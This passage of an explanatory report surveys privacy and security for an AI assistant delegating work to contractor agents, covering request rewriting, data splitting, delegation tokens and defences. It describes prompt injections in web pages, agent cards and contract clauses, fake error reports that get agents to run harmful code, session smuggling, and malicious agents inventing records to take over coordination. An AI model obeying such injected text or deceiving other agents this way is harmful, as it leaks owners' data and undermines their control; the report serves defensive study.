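| Method | General: requests that leaked a needless detail | General: answers as good as GPT-4o's on the full request | Medical: requests that leaked a needless detail | Medical: correct answers |
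|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full request | Sends everything | Standard for comparison | Sends everything | 79.5% |
| Local model alone | 0% | 87.2% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |

Presidio failed on the general requests because it masks names and dates but leaves in details such as diagnoses and device names. Any such filter can hide only the sensitive passages it finds, and *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out that whatever it misses is sent unmasked. PAPILLON leaked least on the general requests, but on the medical ones it leaked often and did worse than the local model alone.

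The new rewriter has the best balance, but it still dropped about 40% of the needed details from general requests and 29% from medical ones. In 6.6% of its rewrites it also made up a sensitive detail, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who had suddenly turned pale. An invented detail in a contract could lead to confident advice about the wrong deal.

In all of these tests, a hosted model answers a single request. A contractor can reply with a question, as the malicious agents in Gomaa and colleagues' test did, so the assistant would have to run its rewriter on every message it sends, not just the first.

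### Why removing names is not enough

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the rewritten requests for subtler problems. It flagged 39.6% of their own rewriter's output for combinations of clues that could identify someone. For example, a request can omit the bicycle company's name but still describe the company closely enough for a reader to recognise it.

The number of people or firms that fit a description, usually called k, is the size of the population (n) multiplied by the share of it that fits every detail (p), so k = n × p. Here is how the description of the bicycle company might narrow the field, with invented figures:

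| What the contractor learns about the client | Share of the remaining companies | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| It is a small company in this country | | 2,000,000 |
| It is a manufacturer | 1 in 10 | 200,000 |
| It makes bicycle parts | 1 in 200 | 1,000 |
| It makes lights | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| It has 10 to 15 employees | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| It is changing its battery supplier | 1 in 5 | 1 |

Each share has to be calculated from the companies still left, not the whole population. Suppose one company in 500 nationally buys lithium batteries. Multiplying the 50 bicycle light makers by 1/500 would give 0.1 companies, but nearly all of those makers buy lithium batteries, so about 50 remain.

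*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles these dependencies. A language model works out which details depend on which, estimates each share, and multiplies the shares. On real forum posts and chatbot conversations, the system came within a factor of five of the researchers' own figure for k about 73% of the time. When k is 1, a stranger searching the internet might not recognise the client, but somebody who already knows those facts about it could, and the battery supplier's staff know most of the facts in the table.

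The contractor's operator may also be able to identify the client company from its login or payment. In that case, a vaguer description mainly protects the company from others who see the data later, such as a subcontractor or a thief who obtains the logs. The assistant would do better to focus on withholding damaging facts, such as the price ceiling.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tried to make PAPILLON hide revealing combinations by rewarding a high k. They scored k as log₂(k) ÷ log₂(400 million), with 400 million as a rough count of English speakers. Increasing k from 1,000 matching people to 100,000 raises the score from 0.35 to 0.58, whereas dividing k by 400 million would put both scores close to zero. They tuned the system on 166 real requests in which people had described themselves, some of which contained no name or address. They then tested it on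 PAPILLON's old test set with six local models.

Answer quality rose for five of the six models. Leakage of names and similar items, which the tuning did not penalise, fell for two models and rose for four. The k score hardly changed. One likely reason is that the estimator defaults to the full 400 million people whenever it finds nothing to count, so five of the models already scored above 93 out of 100 before tuning. Rewarding a high k did not reliably make requests safer, though an assistant might still use such an estimate as a warning before it sends a request.

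Even a request that identifies nobody can reveal what the client is trying to do. In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sensitive values in 100 tasks with placeholders and asked the remote model to guess each task's setting and purpose. Its first guess was right 93% to 99% of the time.

They then had the local model recast each task as a different problem with the same underlying mathematics and translate the solution back afterwards. For example, a request about dividing scarce medical supplies among hospitals became one about finding the cheapest routes through computer networks. The remote model's first guess was now never right, and the system still solved every task. This took about seven rounds of messages instead of one, and roughly four to five times as much text.

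The bicycle company could use this method to disguise a calculation, such as how many batteries to order each month. Wang and colleagues say the method is less suited to questions whose answers depend on context, such as what a particular drug does. It would therefore be less suited to a contract review, where the advice depends on which country's law applies and what the contract covers.

### Splitting the job among several contractors

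The assistant could also split the data among contractors so that each piece is too small to be useful to anyone else. *On Sharing Private Data with Multiple Non-Colluding Adversaries* (Rekatsinas, Deshpande and Machanavajjhala, 2013) gives the example of transcribing medical prescriptions. If one worker types up the patients' names and another the diseases, neither can tell which patient has which disease.

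Rekatsinas and colleagues start from a list of sensitive facts and, for each fact, the pieces of data that together reveal it. Their method then divides the pieces so that nobody receives too much of any revealing set. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, but a contract is small enough for this not to matter. There are 3¹², or 531,441, ways to assign each of twelve clauses to one of three contractors, and a computer can check them all. Working out which clauses are revealing together is harder, and Rekatsinas and colleagues leave that to an expert.

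The company might split its contract like this:

| Who | What they receive | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Legal agent | The late-delivery penalty and liability cap, without names | Somebody is negotiating these terms |
| Pricing agent | The formula for price increases, without volumes | How the price could change, but not the size of the deal |
| Translation agent | The annex in Chinese | What the batteries are, and perhaps who makes them |
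| An operator that runs all three | All of the above | Most of the contract |

The split fails if the contractors pool their data. Rekatsinas and colleagues assume they won't. They argue that competing advertisers have little reason to share data, and that colluding workers in a large anonymous market are unlikely to end up with the same task. Both arguments are weaker for AI agents. One operator can list several agents under different names, and separate operators may rent the same hosted model or hire the same subcontractor. *ToolMinimize* (2026) counts this kind of cumulative disclosure among its main threats.

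Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how well an agent can infer sensitive facts by combining harmless pieces of data. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a harmless table. One table might match customer numbers to names, another the numbers to purchases, and a third might cover insurance claims. An attacking agent questioned each agent in turn and, by combining their answers, could infer that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one.

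When the defending agents reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. The researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. In another version, the defenders shared a record of the questions and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions, and harmless ones succeeded 66% to 70% of the time. Contractors run by the same operator would have no reason to veto anything, and the operator could read all their files without asking.

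Splitting data among more contractors gives each one less of it but creates more pairs that might collude. Suppose each pair has a 5% chance of pooling its data, independently of the others. With three contractors, there are three pairs and a 14% chance that at least one pair colludes. With six, there are 15 pairs and the chance is 54%.

*Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) proposes using workers' answers to estimate how likely each pair is to collude, and choosing workers accordingly. The bicycle company can't do this with agents it has just found, because it has none of their answers. Limiting what each agent may reveal doesn't solve the problem either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows mathematically that a chain of agents can leak much more than the limits on the individual agents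 suggest.

Some parts of the contract can't be reviewed separately. Whether the liability cap is too low depends on whether late-delivery penalties count towards it, how much the deal is worth, and how long the company could last without batteries. An agent that sees only the cap can say whether the wording is clear, but not whether the company should accept the figure. The assistant could judge how the separate answers fit together, but it wanted to hire a lawyer's agent to do that. Splitting works better for jobs made of many independent pieces, such as typing up a thousand invoices.

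### When the task is the sensitive data

Whoever checks whether a penalty clause is enforceable has to read the clause. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes a scheme for details like this, which are sensitive but necessary for the task. The user supplies plausible alternatives for each private detail, and the system uses them to hide the real request among decoys. This might conceal a price, but it would be awkward for a clause, since each alternative would need its own legal analysis. The scheme also depends on the service that answers the requests not colluding with the one that picks the decoys.

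Commercial privacy tools seldom account for such differences between tasks. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 papers and 11 public tools for protecting what people send to language models. All 11 tools offered protection for general chatbot use, and more than half of the papers didn't discuss how their methods could fail. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single tool can combine strong protection, good answers and low cost for every kind of task, so they recommend choosing and testing protections for each use.

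For the penalty clause, the company can accept a weaker answer from its own model, accept that the contractor's operator will read the clause, or look for a contractor that offers stronger assurances, such as sealed hardware that its operator can't look inside. In every case, the assistant can leave out the price ceiling, because the review doesn't require it.

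## Limiting the authority that passes to a contractor

If the contractor can open the folder where the owner keeps the price ceiling, leaving the ceiling out of the request does little to hide it. The assistant therefore has to decide what the contractor may do as well as what it may know.

### Data and authority

People usually delegate authority with an access token, a string of characters that a server issues and later accepts as proof of permission.

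| What the assistant hands over | What the contractor can do | How the company can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the draft | Read it for as long as it keeps the copy | It can't |
| The owner's password | Everything the owner can do | Change the password |
| An access token | The actions the token covers, until it expires | Cancel the token |
| A spending limit | Commit the company to pay up to that sum | Lower the limit, though money already spent is gone |
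| The right to subcontract | Give another agent some of its data and authority | Cancel the contractor's token and every token derived from it |

### The confused deputy

A contractor can misuse its authority without meaning to. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, lost its billing records. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory and had permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

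A confused deputy is a program that another party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Making the compiler check file names would not have worked, because the directory containing the billing file held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file would not have a capability for it.

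The same thing can happen when A hires B and B hires C. Say the assistant (A) gives the legal-review agent (B) access to the contracts folder, and B hires a translation agent (C) for the Chinese annex. C says it needs the pricing spreadsheet "to keep the terms consistent", so B fetches it from the folder and sends it to C. C never had access to the folder, but the company's server receives only a valid request from B.

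*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary delegation by what the requester was entitled to cause. A customer may have a payment service move money without holding any banking authority. But C was not entitled to have the spreadsheet released, so B should have refused. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this mistake because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

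### Passing on less at each step

The standard remedy is attenuation, which means that each agent may pass on only a subset of its own rights. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give an exact version. Every grant names its holder, and B may create a grant for C only if all of these hold:

- C's purpose falls within B's purpose.
- C's kinds of data, operations and destinations are each a subset of B's.
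- C may pass the work on fewer times than B could.

Their prototype has no expiry times, but they note that a deployment could add them. With expiry included, "read this one document for an hour" might look like this:

| | Legal-review agent's token | Translation agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Review the battery contract | Translate the annex for that review |
| Document | The draft, including its annex | The annex |
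| Operations | Read | Read |
| Valid | 14:00 to 15:00 | 14:20 to 14:50 |
| Further handovers | One | None |

At 14:25 the translation agent can open the annex but not the rest of the draft, and it can't create a token for a proofreader. If the legal-review agent tried to give the translation agent the right to edit, the server would reject the new token, because the legal-review agent can't edit the draft either. If the owner cancels the review at 14:30, both tokens stop working. Someone who copies the translation agent's token from a log can't use it without proving that they are the translation agent.

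The server has to check the whole chain to enforce this. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), it works back from the newest token to the first, checking at each link that the signature is genuine, that the rights only narrowed and that nobody has cancelled the token. It never reuses the result of an earlier check.

Some tokens let the holder do the narrowing. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes macaroons, tokens to which a holder adds conditions that restrict their use. A simplified example, in which H is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse:

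signature₀ = H(server's secret key, token's identifier)

signature₁ = H(signature₀, "annex only")

signature₂ = H(signature₁, "expires at 14:50")

The legal-review agent passes the translation agent the conditions but only the last signature. The translation agent can add another condition, but it can't remove the expiry time, because that would require signature₁. The server has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and check the result.

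Ordinary tokens under OAuth, the most widely used standard for granting access, don't allow this, because only the server that issues a token can narrow it (*AIP*, 2026). Kolhe wrote in March that no major identity provider supported macaroons natively (*Control the Chain, Secure the System*, 2026). Kolhe leads AI-agent products at Okta, which sells identity software. For now, the bicycle company would probably have to issue a separate token for the translation agent, so the legal-review agent would have to tell the company about the subcontract.

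The subset rule alone does not enforce a spending limit. If the legal-review agent may spend €20 and allows two subcontractors to spend €15 each, neither exceeds the agent's own limit, but together they can spend €30. The server therefore has to keep one running total for the job and check it against the current limit at every payment. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit, which its owner corrects to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit.

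### What agent software provides by default

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked whether common agent software would limit what an agent could do if an attacker fully controlled its model. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that acquires permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised subagent with too much authority. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps.

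Researchers examined three toolkits for building agents, running LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three prevented any of the four threats by default. The researchers also read the specification of MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. MCP partly prevented the reuse of stolen tokens, because each token works only with a particular server, but it had no rule for narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next. None of the nine existing standards and token designs they compared met all eight security requirements. They didn't assess A2A. The toolkits don't claim to control access, so the result mainly shows that developers have to add those controls themselves.

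Many developers apparently don't require a login for their MCP servers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, which found that more than 40% offered tools without one. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they checked identity.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that checks every tool call outside the model. It blocked all four threats and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited a general-purpose token. Both numbers follow from the setup, since they are the average task size and the size of the simulated environment. The useful result is that the possible damage no longer grows with the size of the company's systems. The test used no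 live model, and the broker failed when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

### Permitted actions in harmful combinations

An agent with permission to read confidential files and permission to send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations to each agent's rights. When authority passes from one agent to another, the two sets of rights combine like this:

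new rights = (resources₁ ∩ resources₂, actions₁ ∩ actions₂, data classes₁ ∩ data classes₂, forbidden combinations₁ ∪ forbidden combinations₂)

The intersection (∩) contains only what is in both sets, and the union (∪) contains everything in either. Delegating further along the chain therefore cannot add permissions or remove prohibitions.

Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 cases, mostly from existing security tests. One set of 609 cases covered office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. In these cases, the test software inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack tricked the model.

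| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In a separate test, the system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action. The system can't distinguish a payment to the wrong person from any other payment if it checks only the type of action. Removing one pair from the forbidden list raised the success rate for stealing data from 0% to 39.9%, so the protection depends heavily on whoever writes the list. An attacker could also read a file in one session and send it in another, because the system keeps no record of past actions after a session ends.

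The bicycle company could apply such a list to its own assistant but would have trouble applying one to a contractor. If the legal-review agent reads the draft on the company's server and then emails the draft from its operator's server, the company's checkpoint detects the reading but not the email.

### Permitted destinations

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested *DelegateGuard* on five tasks. In one, much like the contract review, an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and gives the formatting to a worker agent, but a planted clause instructs the worker to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. The others involved email, calendars, code review and customer records. The researchers ran 45 attacks, planting instructions in documents, shared memory or messages between agents to make the worker send data out, create a grant wider than its own or keep acting after cancellation.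 Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the attacks, and *DelegateGuard* blocked every such action.

In a longer test with conversations between agents, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the system and 9 of 45 with it. All 45 runs without an attack finished their task. The nine leaks were all in code review, where the worker was allowed to post a public comment and could put the secret in it. Code review made up a fifth of the test, so the 20% leak rate reflects the choice of tasks and would have been higher if more of them had involved public destinations.

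The researchers prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores the content of messages. Such a monitor decides based on the sender, purpose, type of data, operation and destination. If it allows a harmless message, it must also allow a secret one that matches on all of these. A contractor's operator is an outsider who can read everything sent to the contractor. A monitor that lets the legal-review agent receive text from the contract file will therefore also let it receive the price ceiling, if somebody has written it in the margin.

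In a related test, a monitor stopped every leak by searching messages for the secret itself, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. When the researchers added one outside address to the original grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. In a version with scripted agents, a simple list of allowed destinations prevented as many leaks as *DelegateGuard*. In ten other cases, a worker acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. *DelegateGuard* blocked all ten, and the list blocked none. Tran-Truong and colleagues declare no competing interests.

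### Where the client agent may send data

The assistant's own outgoing traffic also needs limits, because something it reads, including a contractor's reply, could cause it to send data elsewhere. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at eBay, tested this with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a secret key to the attacker's server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw looked harmless.

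The researchers then ran the simplest version of the attack 30 times against each of several defences:

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Marking the web page as untrusted data | 100% |
| Telling the model never to obey web pages | 67% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| Blocking every address not on an approved list | 0% |

The agent still tried to contact the attacker in every run with the approved list, but the software blocked the request. The list works the same way whichever model the agent uses, whereas a stronger model might follow the written instructions better. The test was easy, though, because the attacker's address was not on the list. Lan and colleagues point out that a real attacker could go through a compromised site on the list, or through an approved site that forwards requests elsewhere.

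The bicycle company's list might contain the addresses of its own servers, its payment provider and the legal-review agent, and the owner would confirm any addition. This would stop the assistant from sending contract details to an unknown site by following a link in the review. It would not stop the assistant from oversharing with the legal-review agent, which has to be on the list.

### Do narrow permissions break useful work?

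Limits on authority often interfere with legitimate work. At Tymshare, every new restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program. Muruaga's system reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how well software can use a task's description to predict the permissions the task needs. On 100 invented office tasks, a small model trained for the purpose withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%. Both exceeded the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for a usable system. Limits based on a worker's department removed 27.9% of the unnecessary risk, weighted by how dangerous each permission was, and adding the small model raised this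 to 84.4%. The higher figure somewhat overstates the gain because it also counts necessary permissions that the model withheld.

Asking the user to approve each action is a poor substitute for limiting the agent's authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. It also describes an assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would prevent a great deal of harm, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix the code, which that token wouldn't allow.

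Their answer is to lend extra authority for short periods, within outer limits that the owner sets in advance. The agent has a budget for borrowing, and borrowing costs more as it approaches a dangerous combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send things out:

cost multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already present)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third. Nobody has tested this proposal yet, but *SkillScope* (2026) offers some evidence for adjusting permissions to the task. It examined add-on agent "skills" that could do more than their tasks required. Deleting the extra permissions substantially harmed legitimate work, whereas allowing them only when a task needed them kept all 249 test tasks working.

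The objection is weaker for a contractor than for a general assistant. The legal-review agent has one job, and the company knows which document it concerns. If the token is too narrow, the agent can pause and ask for more access, which takes a few minutes. The assistant would have to examine that request carefully, though, because a malicious contractor would also make a plausible request for more access.

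### Data already read and answers that are wrong

Cancelling a token stops the contractor from reading the draft again but doesn't remove what it has already read. Parkinson and colleagues' design accounts for this by treating an agent that has read sensitive data as holding it until its context is discarded, even after its permission to read has expired. The company can enforce that rule only on its own agents, so a one-hour expiry limits when the contractor can collect the text but not how long the contractor keeps it.

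Permissions also don't affect the quality of the work. A legal-review agent can open only the draft, do so within the hour, and send its findings only to the assistant, but still report that a €20,000 liability cap is normal for a contract of this size when it is far too low.

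## Replies that redirect the client agent

A contractor's reply can do harm by being wrong or by acting as an instruction to the client. Suppose the review says that the assistant must send last year's supplier contracts to another address to complete the job, and the assistant does so. The company has then leaked those contracts even if every legal judgement in the review is correct, and a lawyer who checked the advice would find nothing wrong.

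### Why models confuse data with instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can accept a customer's name in a slot whose contents it will never run as a command. A language model has no such slot, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the model processes an instruction inside an email through the same attention mechanism (the calculation that weighs each part of the context) as a real instruction from its user. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's text, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that such training offers no guarantee.

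An assistant that ignored every instruction in outside text would be unable to finish some legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox, which an agent must supply to finish the job. The legal-review agent may also have a good reason to write "please send Annex B". The assistant therefore has to judge whether following an instruction serves the owner's purpose, which is much harder than recognising that a sentence is an instruction.

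A contractor is more dangerous here than a poisoned web page because it knows the task, reads the client's answers and can try a different approach if the first one fails. Whoever poisons a page has to write one fixed text without knowing who will read it or why. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a rogue agent can build up false trust over several messages. The malicious agents in Gomaa and colleagues' test worked this way.

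### False error reports

An orchestrator chooses its next step partly from what other agents report, such as "finished", "file not found" or "permission needed". In control-flow hijacking, an attacker fakes such a report so that the orchestrator calls an agent or tool that the task doesn't require. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov demonstrated the attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (March 2025).

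In the simplest example, a user asks to see a text file that contains a fake security error saying the file must be run as a program to open. The file-reading agent passes this error to the orchestrator, which tells another agent to run the file, and the attacker gains control of the computer. The attacker controls only the file, and none of the agents is malicious. The orchestrator treats the error as genuine because it came from a trusted agent, even though the attacker wrote it. This makes the file-reading agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

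Triedman and colleagues tested three toolkits for building agents (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) in five configurations, with models from OpenAI and Google. They ran each variant of the attack ten times. A malicious web page got the system to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the configuration. The paper's figures for individual models imply higher averages for the three AutoGen configurations (67% to 77%), so two sets of results may be swapped. Older prompt injections, which told the agent to do something else, worked at most 1% of the time.

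GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when the user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through a fake error. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, adding a comment not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But a contractor is in a better position than the attacker in this experiment, because it can write the false report itself. The legal-review agent could claim that the draft is damaged and that the assistant has to run an attached repair program.

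*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often newer models act on misleading messages from another agent. It used 975 pairs of business tasks, and the two tasks in each pair were identical except that one agent behaved honestly in one and deceptively in the other. The tests covered three models (MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three protocols, including A2A. In one group of tasks, the deceptive agent falsely claimed authority in its reply, for example to approve a payment.

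Over A2A, such replies got through to the next agent at least 98% of the time, and 89% to 92% of those changed the outcome of the task. Over the Agent Network Protocol, 89% to 97% got through, but only 7% to 19% of those changed the outcome, because later agents reinterpreted the claim or asked for evidence. Some of the A2A percentages are more precise than the number of tasks in the study allows, so they are best treated as approximate. The difference between the protocols still shows that a client can read a hostile reply without harm if something checks the claim before anyone acts on it.

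### Extra turns in a conversation

In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it called agent session smuggling. The client sends an ordinary request over A2A to a contractor that the attacker runs. Before returning the answer, the contractor sends extra questions or instructions in the same conversation, and the client treats them as part of the job.

In two demonstrations, a financial assistant hired a malicious research assistant to summarise market news. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user, which included the user's investments. In the second, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The second attack required knowing which tools the financial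 assistant had, which the first attack could reveal.

In both cases the user also received the news summary. The extra messages were visible in the developers' interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final answer. Unit 42 gave no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. It said the weakness lies in how agents trust each other rather than in A2A itself, so any protocol that supports long conversations would have the same problem.

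### Instructions in the agent card

A contractor can influence a client before being hired, because the client reads its agent card first. In March 2026, Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* simulated a client that collected cards from outside agents and copied their full text into its model's context whenever it had to choose an agent. The attacker controlled only the description on one card.

A user then asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. The model followed an instruction in the agent's card and sent all of this to the attacker's server. It then delegated the booking as usual, so nothing seemed wrong. A limit on where the client may send data, like the approved list that Lan and colleagues tested, would have blocked the transfer even though the model followed the instruction. Keysight reported one scenario and no success rate, and it sells a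 product that simulates the attack. Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* identifies the same weakness, which is that the client puts a third party's text among its own instructions.

Poisoned cards appear to be rare so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people labelled each card independently and then settled their few disagreements, rating 282 cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card told any agent recommending cryptocurrency tools to rank its own product first, which is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft. The labels cover only the cards' text, not the agents' behaviour.

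The researchers also tried using language models to screen cards. The screening model had no tools and no memory, so a card that fooled it could do nothing beyond getting a good rating. Results on the 310 real cards varied widely:

| Screening model | Suspicious or malicious cards it caught | Harmless cards it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 26% |
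| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 46% |

Most cards are harmless, so even with GPT-5.5's 5% error rate, more than a third of the cards it flagged were fine. The nine models tested caught between 26% and 92% of 260 invented hostile cards. A valid signature on a card doesn't help, since the signer may have written the hostile text.

### The show-up attack

An attacker may want its agent included in tasks where it has no role. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to do this. The user's work still gets done and the client does nothing obviously harmful, but the attacker sees more data and gains a say in who does what. For example, the legal-review agent might add a note to its review saying that it now keeps the battery supplier's file and should see all supplier messages first. If the assistant accepts the note and remembers it, the legal-review agent's operator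 can read next month's price negotiations.

The experiment had one orchestrator, which the paper calls the supervisor, and nine subagents for jobs such as payments, email, photos and food delivery. The subagents stand in for contractors, because the researchers had in mind systems whose agents come from different companies, such as a phone's assistant working with agents inside apps. Software outside the models fixed which tools each agent could use. The attacker could not change those permissions, read other agents' memories or contact the orchestrator at will. It could send messages only while doing a job that was properly its own.

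Zhang and colleagues assembled 188 tasks, 155 of them from two existing tests, and determined which agents each task needed. In each session, the attacker got one legitimate job, during which it could send its messages, and two to four ordinary tasks followed. The attack succeeded on a later task if the task didn't need the attacker but the attacker either influenced how the orchestrator assigned it or took over the coordination. The researchers first checked the record of which agent had called which, then had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether the messages showed real influence. With no attack, the same agents took part in tasks that didn't need them only 0.3% to 1.6% of the time.

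They tried six methods on six models. In the results below, the same model played every role:

| What the attacker does | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that its role has grown | 83% | 16% | 80% | 52% | 16% | 1% |
| Invents records of past jobs that went through it | 85% | 99% | 68% | 69% | 63% | 53% |
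| Claims that its job is still running and covers new requests | 85% | 96% | 68% | 68% | 32% | 26% |
| Gets honest agents to recommend it | 87% | 97% | 74% | 70% | 43% | 35% |
| Has accomplices refuse work that doesn't come through it | 64% | 19% | 39% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Cites a web page that it controls | 66% | 79% | 77% | 70% | 53% | 35% |

Claims backed by invented evidence usually worked better than unsupported claims, and recommendations from honest agents always worked better than refusals from accomplices. The honest agents had received a request to keep the attacker informed, and they unknowingly helped the attack by passing it on.

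Being more capable did not make an orchestrator safer. When Qwen3.8 Flash attacked all six models, GPT-5.6-Sol was the easiest to persuade. Attacks that used only the attacker's own messages succeeded 73% of the time against it, compared with 32% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, the claim that an old job was still running worked on GPT-5.6-Sol 93% of the time.

The owner would often have had no reason to suspect an attack. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the orchestrator and Qwen as the attacker, the system still completed 93% of tasks, three percentage points less than without an attack. The drop was easier to notice with GPT-5.6-Sol as the orchestrator, at 11 points when the attacker worked alone and 22 points when other agents were involved. Successful attacks added an average of 4.4 tool calls per task, compared with 0.6 for failed ones, so an unexplained rise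 in tool calls might be a useful warning.

An attack can keep working after the attacker stops if the client agent has stored the attacker's claims in memory. In one sequence of 100 tasks, a Qwen3.8 Flash system received nine attacks, the last at task 63. The attack success rate over the latest 15 ordinary tasks reached 20% to 30% while the attacks continued, then rose to about 67% near task 80. The system had been copying the attacker's claims into its long-term memory, where they remained visible during every later task. The rate later fell as the system completed more ordinary tasks, but not to zero. This was a single sequence, though repeated attacks also became more effective in a separate test. After three attacks, the bare claim of a larger role succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash every time.

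The researchers tested several defences, with mixed results. Telling GPT-5.6-Sol not to trust other agents' claims about their authority cut the success rate of the bare claim from 83% to 26%, but did little against the claim that an old job was still running. Routing every assignment through the orchestrator cut the success rate of that second attack from 85% to 52%. But when honest agents recommended the attacker, the attacker still influenced more than 85% of tasks with both models tested, although it could no longer take over coordination. Letting models reason longer did not reliably help, and it made Qwen3.8 Flash more vulnerable to one method.

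These results come from a simulation in which the orchestrator's normal instructions didn't say whether agents could change their own roles. A company that wrote down its rules on role changes might do better than the undefended systems in the table, but the test of the added instruction suggests that putting those rules in a prompt would not be enough.

### Keeping replies away from decisions

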